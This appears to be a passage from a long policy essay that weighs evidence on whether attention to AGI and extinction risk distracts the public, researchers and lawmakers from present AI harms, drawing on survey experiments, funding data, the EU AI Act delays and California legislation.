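The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point out of five, but didn't consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. Only one result favours the critics. In the second study, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold.

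The third study was larger, and each participant rated every statement instead of one picked at random, so its measurements should be less noisy. The difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, toward more concern, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to +0.4 (own calculation from the unadjusted P of 0.45). A small loss of concern is still possible, but one as large as in the second study is unlikely.

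In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

The first study found that stories about extinction increased concern about immediate harms, but the increase was smaller in the third study and no longer significant after the adjustment. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, overstates these results when it calls them "rather definitive" and argues that such stories clearly increase concern about immediate harms. Hoes described the result more cautiously to the University of Zurich than in her paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

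### What a few headlines cannot show

Participants read five headlines once and answered immediately. People outside the experiment have heard about AGI for years, and the effect of that exposure could differ in size or kind.

The experiment also didn't test the most obvious way one story can displace another, by taking up limited space in a newspaper. The control group read nothing, so the existential headlines didn't replace any other stories. If an editor runs a story about extinction instead of one about deepfakes, readers miss what they would have learned about deepfakes, even if the extinction story doesn't change their opinion of them.

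Ratings have a similar weakness, because a person can give every danger ten out of ten, while a legislature with time for one AI bill has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank the risks, and asked others whether they supported policies on AI or would sign a petition. Those measures would be closer to a real choice, but their article concentrates on the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) still calls the distraction question contested, since the experiments don't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation.

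No exact replication by another team has settled the matter, but one later experiment comes fairly close. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views. To check that a single reading could change views at all, they gave another group excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. Afterwards, the 97 people whose answers they kept thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Their beliefs about AI replacing human workers barely moved, and the data fitted no change about seven times better than a change.

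The experiment by Hou and colleagues offers limited evidence on whether reading about catastrophe makes people forget about jobs. If it did, their beliefs about AI's effect on jobs might weaken. But Hou and colleagues measured those beliefs partly by asking whether AI would match doctors and teachers in 10 to 20 years, which is a forecast rather than a present harm. They also compared people only with their own earlier answers. Because the articles covered social harms as well as extinction, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

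Longer exposure can change opinion about future danger substantially. After a talk and discussion at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who already knew the subject changed their views less. The audience had chosen to attend, and the figures cover only future danger, not whether concern about present harms rose or fell.

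Warnings about extinction may not divert much public energy from present harms. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization* reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to get people to act, and those about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Campaigners who want public pressure on AI companies therefore have a practical reason to talk about present harms, even if they worry more about extinction.

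### The argument about institutions

Arvind Narayanan, co-author of "AI as Normal Technology", used to believe that attention to AGI distracts from present harms. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* reproduces his comment on Hoes and Gilardi's paper. He wrote that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year before the paper appeared. He considered the effect on individual opinion separately from the effect on the coalitions that lobby governments, and thought the worry had proved wrong in both cases. His example was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which he thought had benefited both the safety and the ethics camps.

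Narayanan's view carries some weight because he is a prominent sceptic of AGI forecasts and had no obvious reason to defend them, but it is one observer's reading of a few political episodes. The essay claims that arguments about AI ethics have instead drawn attention away from extinction risk, by making the word "safety" so unpopular in Washington that officials stopped listening to warnings about extinction. As a commenter on the essay noted, Hoes and Gilardi's result doesn't show whether concern about present harms reduces concern about existential ones.

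Most critics state the institutional argument in a sentence or two. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt it from newspaper articles and blog posts so that they could examine each step. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper isn't a neutral party's verdict. The argument has two premises:

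1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to focus their bills on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The table covers the first.

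| Alleged effect | Evidence for it | Reply from Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the alarm |
| Executives dominate policy debates | Several signed the extinction statement | So did academics and many others, and executives are powerful in other industries too |
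| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | Limited | Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline |
| Politicians focus on future AI | Some bills concern only catastrophic risks | Biden's order and California's deepfake laws dealt with present harms |

The reply about investment is convincing. The reply about companies is weaker, because we can infer little about what companies tell legislators in private from how Google handled one embarrassing product. There is too little evidence about companies to support either side. The reply about politicians relies on events in 2023 and 2024, and lawmakers have done a lot since.

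The second premise depends on attention being fixed, so that one subject gains only what another loses. Swoboda and colleagues doubt this, since a person who starts worrying about one danger of AI may notice others. They accept that some choices involve a trade-off. For example, someone worried about bias may want companies to clean their training data, while someone worried about an AI takeover may think that useless. They conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported". That is fair, but few people have tried to measure distraction in institutions, so the lack of support is weaker evidence against the claim than it would be after a serious search.

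### Summits, searches and grants

The critics' best argument concerns *agenda-setting*, the choice of which problems officials discuss before anyone proposes a solution. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, most of them at the Alan Turing Institute in London, make this argument in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024). The paper argues that a narrow, technical idea of safety dominated Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and the G7's talks on AI. It says officials prioritized speculative catastrophes, while the communities AI had already harmed were poorly represented in the decisions. The paper describes a resulting "visibility gap" between what AI was doing to people and what governments talked about.

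Surveys of the public can't refute this argument, because voters can stay worried about deepfakes even when a summit leaves the subject off its programme. The summit's programme gives the argument some support. Of its four round tables on risk, three covered subjects related to existential risk and one covered threats to democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that countries could deal with bias and misinformation better through their own laws and existing international talks. This defence is reasonable only if governments then do deal with those problems at home.

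According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords said that fears that AI threatens human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The committee that issued the warning still thought catastrophic risks couldn't be ruled out.

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues also reviewed 167 papers on the risks and harms of large AI models, most of them from 2018 to 2023, and a substantial number were about bias and discrimination. Academic researchers therefore hadn't abandoned present harms, which counts against the claim that AGI distracted researchers. The paper's evidence about governments consists of a few prominent examples, with no count of what officials discussed and no comparison with earlier years. A gap between research and policy could also have causes other than attention to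 AGI, such as lobbying by companies that would have to pay to comply with stricter rules.

News coverage is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues write that much of the English-language press amplified the story of catastrophe throughout 2023. But ChatGPT had just made every aspect of AI more newsworthy, so coverage of extinction and of bias could both have grown. Coverage of extinction would have displaced coverage of bias only if the latter grew less than it otherwise would have.

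Swoboda and colleagues cite Google search data in which interest in AI ethics and related harms grew or held steady as concern about extinction spread. Copyright may have been an exception. From 2022 to late 2023, interest in copyright tended to be somewhat lower when interest in existential risk was higher, while interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, tended to be somewhat higher. Neither correlation is good evidence of causation, because the same week's news can affect interest in both subjects.

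Some charitable funding grew too. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after the extinction statement. It gave Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. The yearly amount almost quadrupled for the League and rose about 65% for DAIR (own calculation). In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised over $200 million for work on current harms.

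These grants make it hard to argue that alarm about extinction immediately cut off funding for work on present harms. They don't rule out a slower effect, since foundations take months to make decisions. They also show amounts, not shares. If funding for work on present harms doubled while funding for work on AGI grew tenfold, work on present harms would have more money than before but a smaller share of the combined total. The distraction claim concerns only how much money work on present harms would have received without the attention to AGI.

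### Why the EU postponed its rules

European law in 2026 appears to fit the critics' account well. The EU's AI Act places duties on "high-risk" systems, including software that screens job applicants, and most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the Council of the EU's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence*, stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027 and systems built into products until 2 August 2028. Rejected job applicants must therefore wait 16 months longer for protection.

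This delay did not apply to the rules for the most general AI models. The European Commission's AI Office was due on 2 August 2026 to gain its full powers to demand information, order changes and impose fines, according to HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking*. Governments went ahead with supervising the kind of model that appears in AGI forecasts, but postponed the rules for software that may already be treating people unfairly.

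The stated reasons for delaying the rules on high-risk systems have little to do with AGI. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, cites missing technical standards and guidance, and countries that were late in naming the authorities to enforce the rules. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE argued in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) that companies couldn't realistically comply without the standards and guidance. Because the missing standards were for high-risk systems, their absence gave no reason to delay the rules for general-purpose models, and this explains the different treatment without assuming that AGI drew attention away from present harms.

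Money was also a factor in the new timetable, which the Commission estimated would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million in administrative costs. The Commission presented the whole reform as a way to make Europe more competitive, and did so again in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), when the institutions reached a deal in May. Business groups asked for the delay. Charities and citizens who answered the Commission's consultation disputed the need for it, and the consumer organisation BEUC also objected.

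AGI could have played an indirect part if officials feared falling behind partly because they believed extremely powerful AI was close. *Nature*'s editors argued in 2023 that talk of doomsday encourages nations to race. But European leaders began their campaign against red tape in autumn 2024, months before *AI 2027* appeared. The campaign has since produced ten packages of changes to laws on subjects as varied as farming, cars, defence, food safety and animal feed, so it probably didn't start with a forecast about AGI.

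In the same law, the EU banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or that generate child sexual abuse material, with effect from 2 December 2026. The ban wasn't among the main changes the Commission had proposed in November 2025, before the scandal over Grok's images of undressed women and children. Michael McNamara, who helped negotiate the law as a member of the European Parliament, called the ban "a key part of the Parliament's mandate", as quoted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

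European lawmakers could therefore act quickly on a present harm when they wanted to. Cost seems to explain why they banned "undress" apps but postponed the rules on high-risk systems. Few respectable companies lose anything from the ban, whereas the rules affect employers, banks and manufacturers across the continent. Lobbying by those who would have to pay is a likelier explanation for the delay than officials' interest in superintelligence.

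### California's choices

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues count this as evidence against the distraction claim. Newsom feared that the vetoed bill would burden California's AI companies. He also objected, as critics of AGI forecasts often do, that it overlooked smaller, specialised systems that might prove just as dangerous.

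A year later his decisions looked quite different. He signed Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, which requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. He vetoed Senate Bill 7, which would have required employers to tell workers when software helps make decisions about their jobs and barred them from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss someone. Taken alone, these two decisions fit the pattern the critics describe, since he approved a law against future catastrophes and rejected one to protect workers whom software manages today.

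But Newsom said he objected to the workers' bill because its notification duties were too broad and would cover even harmless tools. Like Europe's high-risk rules, the bill would have affected many employers, while Senate Bill 53 applies to a handful of AI companies. In the same session, he signed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. To show that Senate Bill 53 displaced the workers' bill, a critic would need evidence that legislators or the governor had traded one for the other, such as negotiators dropping worker protections to get the catastrophe rules passed.

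Other state laws that cover only catastrophes are a distraction from present harms if legislators would otherwise have passed something broader, but not if they would have passed nothing.

### Whether AI 2027 works as marketing

Some critics think AI companies gain from the distraction. An essay in Undark asks why the people who build and profit from AI are leading the warnings about it, and suggests that pointing to a hypothetical threat demands far less sacrifice from them than dealing with present harms. Marcus made a similar argument about *AI 2027*, calling such texts "practically marketing materials for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic" because these companies raise enormous sums from investors who believe that AGI is near. He thought the story helped them even more because an outside group had written it, which drew attention away from flaws in the companies' own account of progress.

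This is hard to accept as a description of what the people who wrote the scenario want. They have called for independent audits, a ten-year delay to superintelligence and, most recently, an urgent pause or slowdown. Any of these would cost the leading companies money, and the last two would probably cost them a great deal.

Marcus's criticism doesn't depend on the authors' motives, because an investor can believe the scenario's account of rapid progress and ignore its account of extinction. But showing that this matters would require evidence that the scenario attracted money that the companies' products and revenue would not have. The companies' fast-growing revenue already gave investors a simpler reason to buy.

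Warning people about your own product is also a risky way to avoid regulation. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, and that frightening the public about AI would probably bring more rules now. An AI company might still prefer rules about distant dangers to rules about present ones, particularly if it can help write them. The distraction claim needs evidence that companies have actually accepted the first kind of rule to avoid the second. The European case doesn't supply it, because business groups there openly asked for weaker rules, citing cost and competitiveness.

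*AI 2027* reached people in power. Marcus reports that Vice President JD Vance mentioned it by name, and that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was angry and felt misled when Kokotajlo's later dates came out in November 2025. Marcus believes that the White House got its ideas about AI largely from podcasts whose hosts admired the scenario and wouldn't let him reply to it.

It is much easier to show that people read *AI 2027* than that they followed it. Marcus's evidence of its influence is that many of its talking points have resonated in Washington, but officials had reasons to worry about China and to favour American companies before they read it. If they did take the idea of a race with China from the scenario, they took only half of its argument, because in the story racing leads to the disaster. The companies would then have benefited from a reading that its authors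 were trying to prevent. A vivid scenario carries that risk, and stating its aims in a foreword can't remove it.

Krishnan's anger also suggests a rough test. If AGI forecasts had been drawing attention away from present harms, those harms should have received more attention once people lost faith in the forecasts. But in the same month as his complaint, the European Commission proposed postponing its rules on high-risk AI systems. One coincidence on another continent can't settle the question, but it is a reminder that political support for addressing present harms can weaken for reasons unrelated to AGI.
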